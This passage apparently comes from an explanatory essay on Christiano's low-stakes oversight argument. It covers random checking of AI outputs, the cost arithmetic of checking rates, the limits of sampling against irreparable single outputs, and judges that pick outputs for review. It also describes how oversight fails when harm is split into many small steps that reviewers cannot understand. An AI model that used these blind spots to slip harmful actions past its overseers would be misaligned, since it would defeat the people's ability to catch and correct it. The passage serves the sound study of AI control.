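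Christiano argues that retraining on recent decisions can keep the total harm from mistakes small if the training objective is right. A change in the inputs may cause mistakes for a while, but the system adapts. The mathematical guarantee covers convex problems, where training can't get stuck in a poor local solution. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, though Christiano expects similar behaviour. The argument requires only an unbiased estimate of each decision's value, so checking decisions at random can be enough if the training algorithm reweights the results correctly.

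If a single output can do irreparable harm, checking outputs at rate b stops it only with probability b, even if the check is perfect and happens before the output takes effect. At a rate of 1.1%, about 99 in 100 such outputs get through.

The square-root rule doesn't apply here either. If each output has a chance q of causing harm H, the cost per output is cb + q(1 − b)H, which is linear in b. If qH is greater than c, the developers should check every output, and if it is smaller, random checks cost more than they save. If H equals the price of 100 million checks, checking everything is worthwhile when q is above one in 100 million, but showing by random sampling that q is below that level would take about 300 million clean checks.

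Developers can use a judge to select the most dangerous outputs for checking, but any it misses go through unchecked. They can also try to lower the stakes, for example by delaying an AI agent's actions so that someone has time to cancel them.

Low stakes don't guarantee safety. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still cause great harm there if people couldn't understand the individual steps. In the cost model, K would then be infinite, because reviewers who can't recognise a harmful step give it the same verdict as a harmless one. No sampling rate would trigger an alarm, and retraining on those verdicts would reinforce the harmful steps as well as the harmless ones.
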